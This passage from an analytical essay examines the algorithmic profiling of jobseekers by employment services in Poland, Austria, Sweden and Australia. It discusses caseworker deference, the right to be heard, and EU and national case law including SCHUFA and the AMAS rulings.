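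Larger surveys mostly ask the general public about hypothetical cases. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (Szafran and Bach, 2024) analyses 3,697 written answers in which members of a German panel explained how fair they found various automated decisions. It sorts their reasons into 23 categories under four themes: the human side of decisions, poor data, the effects of AI on society and the properties of AI itself. Many of these concerns are not about accuracy, so a service could improve its predictions without satisfying the people who hold them.

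People do not always prefer a human decision. Szafran and Bach cite a Dutch survey in which 958 adults, on the whole, thought AI would decide more fairly, and a study in which 446 North Americans felt more respected when a human manager was involved. The preference also depends on who the human is. In an online experiment, unemployed women were more likely to choose an algorithm to assess their job prospects when the alternative was a man than when it was a woman.

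Researchers at the University of Mannheim concluded that people accept algorithms only if humans have the last word, according to India Education Diary's *Algorithms are accepted*. The Austrian employment service's experience suggests that giving humans the last word may not be enough. The service planned to sort jobseekers by whether their chances of finding work were high, medium or low, and its staff would have confirmed or corrected every result, as *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) describes. Many people still objected, partly because the algorithm deducted points from women, and more from mothers.

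The best recent experiment concerns hiring by private employers. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 people looking for work in the United States to choose between pairs of hiring systems. Each person made eight choices. The researchers varied six features of the systems at random, including how many qualified applicants a system wrongly rejected. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that someone chose a system:

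| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human assessment from the start | +12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
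| An independent body checks for bias | +6.8 |

Having a human decide mattered to respondents about as much as avoiding two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. But the survey did not tell them how often the human disagreed with the AI. They may have pictured someone who reads each application carefully, whereas Polish staff made the final decision and changed about 1 profile in 170. A survey that also stated the override rate would show whether people value the human decision itself or the independent judgement they expect from it.

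Wang and colleagues also tested why people value an appeal. If its only purpose is to correct mistakes, it should be worth more when mistakes are common. Let *e* be the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejects, and *a* the share of those rejections that an appeal would reverse. An appeal then raises a qualified applicant's chance of getting through by

e × a

If *a* is one half, an appeal is worth 5 percentage points when the system wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants, and 15 points when it wrongly rejects 30 per cent. But offering an appeal had almost the same effect on respondents' choices at every error rate. Before looking at the data, the researchers had decided to treat any change of less than five points as negligible, and the change in the appeal's effect was clearly smaller than that.

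This suggests, but does not prove, that people value being able to appeal partly for its own sake. Respondents did not know how well the appeal worked, and some may have assumed that an employer with a careless system would also run careless reviews. If they thought that *a* fell from one half to one sixth as the error rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent, an appeal would be worth 5 points in both cases. In addition, the lowest error rate was 10 per cent, so nobody had to say whether they would want an appeal against a system that never made mistakes.

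The participants were choosing a review that could reverse a rejection. Even if people value appeals for their own sake, the experiment does not show how much they would value a review that could not reverse the decision.

### Being heard when nothing can change

In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, even people who spoke only after the experimenter had set their work target found the procedure fairer than people who never spoke did. A sense of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking. Participants who received relevant information about the task also thought the procedure fairer than those who received irrelevant information or none did, which is another reason to give jobseekers a proper explanation.

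Other studies disagree about whether voice matters without influence. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* surveyed 157 production workers about budgeting in their organisation. Workers' voice was linked to a sense of fairness through the control it gave them. The survey did not confirm any separate benefit from expressing their views, though with so few people it could easily have missed a small one. In two studies of people who appraised their own written work, those who valued the chance to do so thought the process fairer, but how much they expected to influence the result made no clear difference.

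A lost place on a course also matters far more than a target in a laboratory task, so the Lind result may not carry over to an employment office. Suppose it does, and Marta's caseworker gives her an hour, asks good questions and takes notes. The software has already issued the refusal, and nobody in the office can change it. Marta goes home feeling that someone has listened to her, but it is still an open question whether the procedure was fair.

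This approach has some merit. The caseworker treated her with respect, which mattered a great deal to the Berlin participants, and may have learned something useful for a later plan. Keeping the decision fixed may also make it more accurate, since Swedish caseworkers who overrode the tool seem to have made allocations worse on average. And officials often have to apply rules regardless of personal circumstances. If the law pays a pension from the age of 67, a man of 64 cannot get one by explaining his situation, and few people would call that procedure unfair.

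In the pension example, the official will pay the man if he shows that the office recorded his date of birth wrongly and that he is really 67. The facts may leave him with nothing to say that would help, but the official still takes them into account. But nothing Marta could say would change her result, even proof that half her file belonged to someone else. Her procedure is unfair for that reason, however pleasant the meeting was.

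Fairness requires that a relevant fact could change the result, even if jobseekers rarely have one. A caseworker who overrides recommendations at random does not meet this standard.

The service could reply by making its rule more like the pension rule, announcing that coaching goes only to people who score below 65 per cent and that jobseekers may correct the entries in their file but not add anything else. Marta could then report her wrist injury, have the caseworker run the model again and perhaps get a place. This would keep caseworkers' hunches out of the decision, and it would be more honest than a hearing that changes nothing.

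It would still leave out the software she has never used. A pension rule can ignore everything except age because the law makes age the condition for payment. The service wants to help people who would otherwise struggle to find work, and the score only estimates who they are. If Marta has good evidence that the estimate is wrong, the service needs a better reason for ignoring that evidence than the lack of a box on the form. Lack of time might be a good enough reason in a minor decision, but it is harder to accept when someone goes months without help as a result. The comparison with pensions also fails if people cannot check how the rule applies to them. Anyone can tell whether they are 67, but nobody could work out from a Swedish letter how far they were from the cut-off.

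It also matters whether Marta knows that the refusal is final. A caseworker who tells her so, and then asks what else might help, is being honest about what the conversation can achieve. If the caseworker lets her think she might still persuade someone, her satisfaction rests on a false belief. A satisfaction survey would not reveal the difference, because she might give the same answer in either case.

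## What the right to be heard requires when an official relies on a recommendation

If Marta took her refusal to court, the judges would ask what the service told her before the meeting, what the caseworker did with her answer, and whether there was a decision she could challenge. They would not ask whether she felt heard. If they found no such decision, she could lose before they considered the software.

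### The parts of the right

A full right to be heard has six parts: notice of the case, access to the material behind it, a chance to comment before the decision, real consideration of the comments, reasons for the decision, and an appeal. A jobseeker who cannot appeal will find it hard to enforce the other five, so the appeal is included here even though lawyers often treat it as a separate right.

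Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice set out most of these parts. In *Sopropé* (2008), customs officials were claiming unpaid duty from a Portuguese shoe importer. The Court held that before officials take a decision that significantly affects someone, they must let her comment effectively on the information they intend to use. She can then correct an error or tell them about her situation, and they must consider her comments "with all requisite attention".

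In *M.M.* (2012), Ireland had refused a Rwandan man asylum and then refused him a second form of protection without hearing him again. The Court held that the first hearing did not satisfy his right to be heard on the second decision. It also held that officials must examine each case carefully and impartially, and give reasons specific enough for the person to understand a refusal. By the same logic, Marta's answers to the registration questionnaire would not replace a chance to comment on the refusal itself. But the Court did not interpret the asylum rules as requiring the minister to send the man the proposed reasons for refusal in advance.

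Marta can use these judgments only if EU law governs her case. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the right to be heard, access to one's file and the duty to give reasons, but it binds only the EU's own institutions. The Court left this unclear in *M.M.*, where it applied the article's wording to an Irish minister, and clarified it in *YS* (2014). National authorities must respect the right to be heard as a general principle of EU law, but only when they act within its scope. Coaching for unemployed people is usually a national matter, so Marta would probably need to rely on a national rule.

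Under section 25 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, before an authority makes a decision, it must tell the person concerned about all material significant to that decision and give her a set time to comment. The authority can skip this step if it is obviously unnecessary, or in a few other situations, such as urgent cases. Other sections let her see the material in her case and require clear reasons for decisions that affect her more than slightly. More specific laws and ordinances can override these rules.

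A profiling recommendation seems to be "material of significance" whenever the caseworker relies on it. It is harder to say how much of the basis for the recommendation the service must disclose. Swedish caseworkers in 2022 saw the category the tool assigned but not the score, so they could not have shown a jobseeker how close she was to the cut-off.

### What Marta would have to prove

Deference can undermine each part of the right, but Marta would need different evidence for each:

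| Part | What could go wrong | Evidence Marta would need |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody tells her that the system has recommended refusal | The invitation to the meeting and the notes of what the caseworker explained |
| Access | The caseworker relies on entries or a score that Marta has not seen | A copy of the file as it stood that day, with the recommendation |
| Chance to comment | The refusal takes effect before the meeting | The times at which the system issued the refusal and the meeting began |
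| Consideration | The caseworker lets her talk and then signs what is on the screen | Notes of the meeting, or an instruction to follow the system whatever people say |
| Reasons | The service lists the model's main factors and does not mention the missing software skills | The letter, and her own record of what she said |
| Appeal | The reviewer checks only that the caseworker followed the system | The reviewer's reasons |

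Most of these failures come from how the service has set up its procedure. Even a caseworker who thinks hard about every case cannot disclose a score she can't see. Deference in the strict sense could occur even in an office with excellent notices and open files. It mainly breaches the duty to consider comments, which is also the hardest breach to prove.

In *Sopropé*, the Court told the Portuguese judges to consider how much time had passed between the importer's comments and the decision, and whether officials could have taken due account of the comments in that time. An employment service's computer logs could provide the same kind of evidence. If the caseworker signed Marta's refusal a minute before the meeting began, the breach is obvious. But a signature ten minutes after the meeting ended proves very little, since that is long enough to decide that a software course would not help.

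A letter that doesn't mention the software problem is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. Courts do not usually expect officials to answer every point a person makes, and a caseworker may have considered a point without writing it down. A fixed template like Sweden's makes it even harder to tell whether the caseworker did.

Even if Marta proves a breach, the decision may stand. In *M.G. and N.R.* (2013), which concerned two men whom the Dutch authorities were holding for deportation, the Court of Justice held that a breach of the right to be heard overturns a decision only if the outcome might otherwise have been different. Marta could meet this test, because the missing software skills bear directly on her chance of finding work. Someone whom the service refused correctly but without listening could not, so EU law leaves some unfair procedures without a remedy.

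The test could also favour services whose caseworkers never depart from a recommendation. Such a service might argue that Marta's comments would have made no difference because comments never change its decisions. A court should reject that argument and ask what a caseworker who properly considered the comments might have decided. Otherwise, a service could use its habitual deference as a defence.

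### Discretion that nobody uses

Common-law countries have a second rule that applies more directly to deference. If parliament gives an official discretion, she must not "fetter" it by binding herself in advance so that she no longer decides individual cases.

The leading English case, *British Oxygen* (1970), involved a threshold much like a profiling cut-off. The Board of Trade refused investment grants for any item costing under £25, so it rejected the company's application for gas cylinders, which cost about £20 each but over £4 million in total. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many similar applications may develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule, provided it stays willing to listen to anyone with "something new to say". The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the Board had listened to the company and had kept to its policy.

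An official can also fetter her discretion by handing it to someone else. In *Lavender* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission, explaining that his policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister did not object. The judge quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. The housing minister could give his colleague's opinion great weight but could not let it settle every case.

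By these standards, Marta's service may use a 65 per cent cut-off and follow it nearly every time, but it may not refuse to consider whether her lack of software skills justifies an exception. The caseworker does not need the power to make that exception herself. The discretion usually belongs to the service, which can reserve exceptions for a committee, as the Swedish service did. This arrangement would fetter the service's discretion only if the committee never seriously considered a request or caseworkers never passed one on.

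The company in *Lavender* could prove its case because the minister had put his policy in writing. Marta is unlikely to find anything so clear. Under Poland's handbook, caseworkers could change a profile, though they almost never did. An override rate near zero would not prove fettering, because caseworkers may have agreed with the system. The evidence would be stronger if 200 people had each raised a relevant fact that the questionnaire did not cover and the service had not changed a single decision. Few jobseekers could collect that evidence, and a service could not provide it unless it recorded what people said.

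### Australia's cancelled payments

The proof was much easier in Australia, where software removed a discretion that parliament had just created. Australian jobseekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other duties without a good excuse face a series of penalties. At the third, they lose their benefit for four weeks and have to apply again. Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose this penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" so that officials could spare someone if the penalty would be pointless or excessive, for example when a person misses a morning appointment but turns up that afternoon.

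Nobody changed the software. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official still judged whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official found no excuse and recorded the failure, the system cancelled the payment immediately, without anyone considering whether to cancel it. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people before the employment department paused them in July 2024.

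The officials had no recommendation to follow or reject, so this was not deference. Once they rejected the excuse, the software made the remaining decision. Most of the officials may not have known they had any discretion. The department believed the amendment merely described existing practice, so it changed neither its procedures nor its guidance. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the amendment would do.

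Because the fault lay in the system, jobseekers could prove it from the old law, the new law and the unchanged software, without showing what any official had been thinking. Marta's caseworker, however, has a button for departing from the recommendation, so the service can always reply that the caseworker could have used it.

The Australian case also gives a rough idea of how much it matters when no official considers a case. The department decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the department had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people. By the department's own assessment, proper consideration would therefore have changed the result for about two-thirds of them. That estimate is uncertain because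 the reviewers were judging cases up to three years old and may have given people the benefit of the doubt.

The Ombudsman thought this approach was unfair because even people who might have lost their payments anyway had lost them unlawfully, and because anyone refused compensation for the agencies' mistake had to find old information to dispute the refusal. The department was in effect applying a version of the test from *M.G. and N.R.*, under which a procedural failure counts only if it might have affected the outcome.

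The power to cancel payments for these repeated failures is still on hold. In August 2026 Simon Duggan, secretary of the department (DEWR), wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the power would stay paused until safeguards were in place, and that the government had committed to human involvement in key parts of the process. He expected the power to resume in early 2027. DEWR restarted two other penalty powers on 26 October 2026. In 2022 parliament ordered DEWR to adopt a framework on automation that covers natural justice, the common-law name for a fair hearing before an unbiased decision-maker, but the framework is still a draft.

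### Steps that do not count as decisions

Courts usually review decisions rather than the steps that lead to them, because an authority could hardly function if people could sue over every memo and interim assessment. Someone who objects to a step can normally wait for the final decision and then argue that the step was flawed.

This works for Marta because her caseworker signs a refusal, but not when a step settles the matter without a decision following, as when a score delays someone's meeting.

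In Australia, an official assesses whether jobseekers can do what their job plan requires before they enter the stage at which they can lose money. Between July and September 2024, officials made 3,820 of these assessments and found that 51 per cent of the people could not, usually because they had disclosed something new. Those people returned to the start with a clean record, while the others faced penalties. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that nobody can appeal against the assessment, because it is an administrative process and not a decision under social security law. The five demerits that lead to it are not reviewable either.

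### Poland's missing appeal

The Polish courts dealt with this problem in a case about profiling itself. Polish jobseekers had few of the six parts of the right. Some did not know they were being profiled. One told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that the official "just caught me off guard" with the questions, and that he had never learned his profile. Jobseekers also could not see which answers the caseworker had ticked, so they could not correct a misunderstanding. The Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016) points out that they could not request a new profile on the ground that the first was wrong.

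In December 2016 Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, the Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2016), asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the system. The Commissioner made three complaints:

- The employment act gave jobseekers no adequate appeal against their profile.
- The act left it to a minister to decide how profiling worked and which personal data it used, when the constitution required parliament to set such rules by statute.
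- The minister's regulation, which listed the data, was therefore also unconstitutional.

*Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the full judgment of the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, sets out the arguments on the first complaint. The Commissioner argued that a profile could exclude a jobseeker from a form of help even when the local office offered it. The jobseeker could perhaps complain under general administrative law, but the Commissioner considered this inadequate. The office did not issue the profile as a formal decision or have to give reasons for it, so a court would have had nothing to examine. There was also no deadline for dealing with a complaint.

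The speaker of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, replied that profiling was a "technical act" in which an official talked to a jobseeker and assessed the facts, without finally settling anyone's rights. The speaker added that courts could already examine profiling indirectly. For example, someone removed from the unemployment register for refusing to be profiled could appeal, and the authorities would then have to look at how the profiling had been carried out.

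This route was of little use to someone who only thought her profile was wrong. To reach a court by refusing, she would first have had to lose her status as unemployed, and with it her public health insurance. The speaker pointed out that she could still register as a "person seeking work" and get some help, such as job placement, but that did not let her contest the profile.

The labour minister defended the lack of an appeal on practical grounds. Nobody recorded the interviews, so an appeal body would have had to judge a conversation it had not heard and, in effect, repeat the profiling. Appeals were public, so they might also have exposed private details. The minister added that the service was voluntary and that jobseekers could request a new profile at any time.

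Some of these arguments are weak. If nobody can check an interview because nobody recorded it, the obvious remedy is to keep a record, and the software already stored the chosen answers. Many appeals also routinely repeat an assessment. The privacy concern is more serious, though a service could address it by holding closed hearings.

### What the Tribunal decided and left open

The Tribunal's five judges ruled unanimously on 6 June 2018 (official English text in Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed K 53/16*, 2018). They rejected the Commissioner's first complaint, holding that the act was constitutional even though it provided no separate appeal against a profile. They upheld the second complaint because the act left the rules of profiling to a ministerial regulation, and they struck down that clause with effect twelve months after the judgment's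 publication. They discontinued the rest of the case.

People often summarise the judgment more broadly than this. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur write that profiling violated data protection standards "on procedural grounds", which is right only if it refers to the procedure for making the rules. The Tribunal sided with the government on the procedure that a jobseeker went through.

The Tribunal did not prohibit public authorities from profiling unemployed people or using an algorithm to do it. It did not rule on the regulation's list of personal data, the constitutional right to private life or the European Convention on Human Rights, all of which the Commissioner had raised. Nobody had asked it whether the points were accurate or discriminatory, or whether caseworkers deferred to the result. The judgment therefore does not establish whether a caseworker's deference is lawful.

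In a separate order, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny told parliament and the minister that the law on profiling had gaps they needed to close. One was the lack of a framework for asking to change a profile, which contradicts the minister's claim that jobseekers could simply request a new one. Such an order does not give jobseekers any rights.

Parliament abolished profiling in 2019, although it could probably have satisfied the judgment by copying the rules into the act, with the same questions and points and still no appeal. Flaszyńska attributes the decision mainly to the judgment, but also to an evaluation carried out in the employment offices.

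The official explanation of the repeal bill, published by the Sejm, stated that the caseworker took "the final decision" on the profile. In the Tribunal, the state had argued that the profile was not a final decision. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker may have the last word on a profile that does not grant or refuse a course. But together they meant the state could tell a jobseeker who objected that a computer had decided that the caseworker was responsible, and tell one who wanted to appeal that there was no final decision to challenge.

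### The cost of hearings and the case for consistency

A service could object that it does not have the staff time for all this. If a Greek counsellor with 665 clients spent ten more minutes listening to each, she would need about 111 hours, or three working weeks. She would have to take that time from other work, perhaps from helping people to find jobs.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed what the person stood to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what it would cost the government. It allowed officials to stop a man's disability benefit without an oral hearing beforehand, because he had been able to respond in writing and could have a full hearing later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, which people depended on to survive. By this reasoning, a jobseeker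 who may lose her income has a stronger claim to a hearing than one who may miss a coaching course.

Australian records show that talking to a jobseeker can change the outcome. Between April 2022 and July 2024, officials investigated 18,170 alleged failures that private employment contractors had reported. After speaking to the jobseeker, they rejected 27 per cent of the reports, most commonly because of illness or confusion about what the person had to do. A jobseeker can usually explain past events like these better than anyone, but a conversation about her future chances of finding work may well be less productive.

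A hearing can also take little staff time. The importer in *Sopropé* commented in writing, and EU law does not generally entitle people to speak to an official in person. An employment service could send each jobseeker the recommendation and the entries it is based on a week before the meeting, and ask what is wrong or missing. Most people might have nothing to add, which would leave the caseworker more time for those who did.

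The Polish government's argument that profiling makes decisions consistent is harder to answer, because treating people alike is also part of a fair procedure. *British Oxygen* partly reconciles consistency with a hearing by letting an authority apply the same policy to everyone and make exceptions only for new and relevant facts. If Marta gets coaching because she has never used the standard software, the service can offer it to the next bookkeeper for the same reason.

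But the next bookkeeper may not mention it. In the Australian cases that the Commonwealth Ombudsman reviewed, the outcome of an assessment depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and how willing they were to tell a stranger about their lives. A right to be heard can therefore favour confident people over those who are ashamed, ill or unsure of the language. The service could reduce this advantage by having caseworkers ask everyone which programs their last job used and which ones current vacancies require, and write down the answers. Either Marta or the other bookkeeper could then show a court what she had said.

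## When human involvement counts in law

EU data protection law may help Marta more than her national right to be heard. But its strongest protections cover only fully automated decisions, and her caseworker signed the refusal.

### Article 22 and the caseworker's signature

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law permits it and protects the person's rights. An employment service would normally need such a law, and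 stricter conditions apply if it uses health data.

When an automated decision is allowed, the person affected can contest it, give her own point of view and ask for a human to intervene. She can also ask how the system reached the decision.

According to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, someone who routinely applies automatic profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If "solely" meant that no human took any part, a service could avoid Article 22 by having someone click "confirm" at the end of each case, and Marta would have fewer rights than if the software had refused her by itself.

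Marta's caseworker has the authority, and probably the competence, to depart from a recommendation but almost never does. The guidelines do not settle whether such rarely used authority is enough for the caseworker's involvement to count in law.

### The score as the decision

The Court of Justice approached the problem differently in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

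Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automatic. Its effect depended on what lenders did with it, and the German court had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse credit in almost all cases. The score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

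On this approach, the relevant decision is the score, which no human took part in calculating, so nobody has to find out how carefully the lender's staff read the application. The Court worried that people might otherwise get no explanation of their score. SCHUFA could refuse to explain it because it had not made the lending decision, and the lender usually could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

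The Court also rejected the argument that a score is merely a preparatory step. The Polish government made a similar argument about profiles. In principle, Article 22 could cover a score that makes a jobseeker wait longer for a meeting, although a few weeks' delay may not be a significant enough effect.

An employment service can argue that *SCHUFA* doesn't apply to it because it usually calculates the score and makes the decision itself, so there is no gap in legal protection between two organisations. It can also dispute how much a score must influence a decision for the ruling to apply. The Court didn't need to set a threshold because lenders refused nearly everyone with a poor score. The wording also differs between languages, as the English text says "strongly" while the German says *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively".

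### Evidence about a caseworker who almost never overrides

If a court copied the German finding about lenders, it would count how often an unfavourable recommendation led to a refusal. A caseworker who overrides 1 per cent of recommendations would then look much like a bank that follows SCHUFA. But this would treat the northern and southern offices alike, although the southern caseworkers would have made the same decisions without the system. A better measure is how much showing the recommendation changes decisions, which is 19 percentage points in the north and zero in the south. This measure fits the Court's wording better, because someone who would have reached the same decision anyway has hardly drawn on the score. However, a service that has never hidden its recommendations cannot calculate it, and a court would have to rely on other evidence:

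| Evidence | Suggests that the score decides | Suggests that the caseworker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cases just above and below the cut-off | The share refused jumps | The share refused hardly changes |
| Views recorded before the recommendation appears | Caseworkers change them to match it | Caseworkers mostly keep them |
| Relevant new facts from jobseekers | The result stays the same and the notes give no reason | The result sometimes changes, or the notes explain why not |
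| Rules on departing from the system | Departing needs approval or extra work | Following and departing take the same effort |
| Time for each case | Too short to read the file | Long enough to read it and ask questions |

The service should have to produce most of this evidence. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they handle personal data lawfully, and a jobseeker cannot compare her case with thousands of others.

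Human involvement may count in law for some of a service's decisions and not for others. In Sweden in 2022, the tool's recommendation seemed to make no difference to whether people near the cut-off got a programme, but no caseworker overrode it to give someone coaching, a step that needed a committee's approval. The lack of overrides does not prove that the tool decided who got coaching, but a court could reasonably treat coaching differently from training. The service has since abolished the committee, so the Swedish data protection authority cannot use the 2022 records to settle its investigation of the tool.

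The tool would not necessarily be illegal even if it were found to make the decisions, because Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act allows authorities to make decisions automatically. The question would then be whether Swedish law protects jobseekers well enough, for example by letting them reach a human who can change the result.

### An explanation that someone can use

In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An agency that wants to protect a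 trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

The trade news site PPC Land reports in *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. An Austrian court has since required a credit agency to explain its use of personal data in a way that the people concerned can understand.

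To meet this standard, Marta's service could tell her that she scored 68 per cent, that the cut-off was 65, and that a health limitation would have lowered her score to 54. She would know at once which entry to correct. A full list of the inputs would also show her that none of them concerned software. The letters the Swedish service used to send would probably not meet the standard, because they listed factors without the facts behind them.

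But Marta is entitled to this explanation only if Article 22 covers her case. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), confirmed this limit in June 2026. A man had asked a credit agency to explain his score. The lower court found that a mail-order company had looked it up in 2019, and that the company could use such scores to refuse customers payment by instalments or invoice. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the ruling because the lower court had to identify an actual decision about him and the part the score played in it, not just the possibility that someone had used the score against him.

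Marta has a letter refusing her coaching, so she can at least point to a decision. She would still have to show that the score largely determined that decision before she could insist on learning how the score worked. The general right of access to personal data would help her, because it should give her the entries in her file and the score.

### Austria's three groups

Austria's employment service, the AMS, spent ten years developing and defending a profiling system, AMAS, on the basis that caseworkers would make the final decision. AMAS used ten kinds of information, including age, sex, education, health, care responsibilities and the regional labour market, to sort jobseekers into three groups, which its developers defined in 2018 documentation. People had high prospects if they had more than a 66 per cent chance of at least 90 days' work within seven months, and low prospects if they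 had less than a 25 per cent chance of at least 180 days' work within two years. Everyone else went into the middle group.

People with medium job prospects would get the most support from the AMS, Austria's public employment service. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the AMS would mainly try to place people with high prospects in jobs quickly. People with low prospects would still have access to 90 to 95 per cent of its measures, but not to expensive specialist training.

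The AMS told caseworkers to discuss the result with the jobseeker and to record any disagreement in the support agreement. It expected them to consider motivation, addiction, debt and housing, none of which the model included. Allhutter and Mager (2021) call the plan "semi-automated" profiling in *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit*. The GDPR has no such category, so the courts had to decide whether Article 22 covered it.

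In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, when caseworkers would have had to start using it, unless the AMS had found a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that profiling produced new information about people, so the law had to mention it expressly. It also doubted the promise that caseworkers would decide. The guidelines were internal, so nobody outside the AMS could enforce them, and caseworkers with less time for each interview might routinely adopt the score.

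The AMS appealed and won in December 2020. The Federal Administrative Court held that Article 22 covered only decisions without any human intervention, and that the guidelines clearly required some. If caseworkers copied the scores anyway, that would raise the issue of whether the AMS had supervised them properly, which was not part of the case. On this reasoning, caseworkers' deference to the scores could never bring a system under Article 22 as long as the rules required staff to use their own judgment.

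The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected that reasoning two weeks after *SCHUFA*. Its judgment, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), applies the EU Court's test to a single authority that both calculates the score and makes the decision. Formally separating the calculation from the decision does not take the score outside Article 22. The guidelines and training might show that caseworkers did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but AMAS could still be decisive.

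The judges accepted that the employment service act listed the data clearly enough for ordinary use. But they found nothing in it that would permit an automated decision under Article 22, and they left open whether some other legal basis existed. They also did not rule on whether AMAS was decisive, because the lower court had not established which other factors caseworkers considered, how much weight those factors had or how caseworkers were supposed to use the score. They sent the case back for a hearing on these questions.

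### What persuaded the court in 2025

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, but this time it examined how caseworkers were meant to use the system. PPC Land lists the safeguards that it relied on:

- Caseworkers had to interview the jobseeker before settling on a group.
- They were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the score when their own assessment differed, and the system could not overwrite their correction.
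- They received training on what the model left out, and could see details of why it had chosen a group.
- Each regional office had someone who could check a doubtful result.
- The AMS monitored how often caseworkers made changes, so that it could step in if they accepted results routinely.
- Jobseekers could complain to an ombudsman.

These are much better conditions than Polish caseworkers had. The duty to depart from a wrong score matters most, since it gives a caseworker who disagrees a reason to act. Monitoring could also have revealed a very low override rate, but not whether caseworkers deferred to the scores or agreed with them.

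There was much less evidence about what caseworkers would actually have done. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court replied that there were "no indications" that AMS caseworkers would use AMAS as a decisive factor despite the guidelines and controls. But the AMS had run only a voluntary pilot, so nobody could observe how caseworkers behaved once they had to use the system for every client. The same court had also relied mainly on rules and training when it ruled for the AMS in 2020. It considered them in more detail in the new ruling, but still relied heavily on the assumption that caseworkers would follow them.

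Later that month, the data protection authority decided an easier case, in which no caseworker was involved. An energy supplier had automatically turned a customer away because of her credit score. The authority found that the credit agency, KSV1870, had breached Article 22, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*.

Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. It also describes the ruling as supporting the continued use of AMAS, but the system no longer exists. The ban had obliged the AMS to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020, and the AMS lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million, as VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports. Johannes Kopf, the head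 of the AMS, said that it would not revive AMAS and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof has kept its 2023 test and repeated it in the credit case of June 2026.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates some of the same systems differently. Once its rules for them apply, which they do not yet, they will cover a system even if a caseworker signs off on the decision.

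The strictest duties for permitted systems cover "high-risk" uses, which the Act lists in Annex III. The entry on employment mainly concerns employers who recruit or manage staff. Employment services are more likely to come under the entry on public authorities that assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or grant, reduce or withdraw them. A tool that helps to decide who loses unemployment benefit fits this description well. It is less clear whether the entry covers a tool that allocates coaching, because a service could argue that coaching is not essential.

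The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, but not systems that profile people. An employment service that profiles jobseekers therefore could not avoid the Act's requirements by promising that caseworkers will decide for themselves. It might avoid them if its tool is not an AI system under the Act's definition. Poland's points system would probably fall outside that definition because officials wrote all the rules. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, so the Act might not have covered AMAS either.

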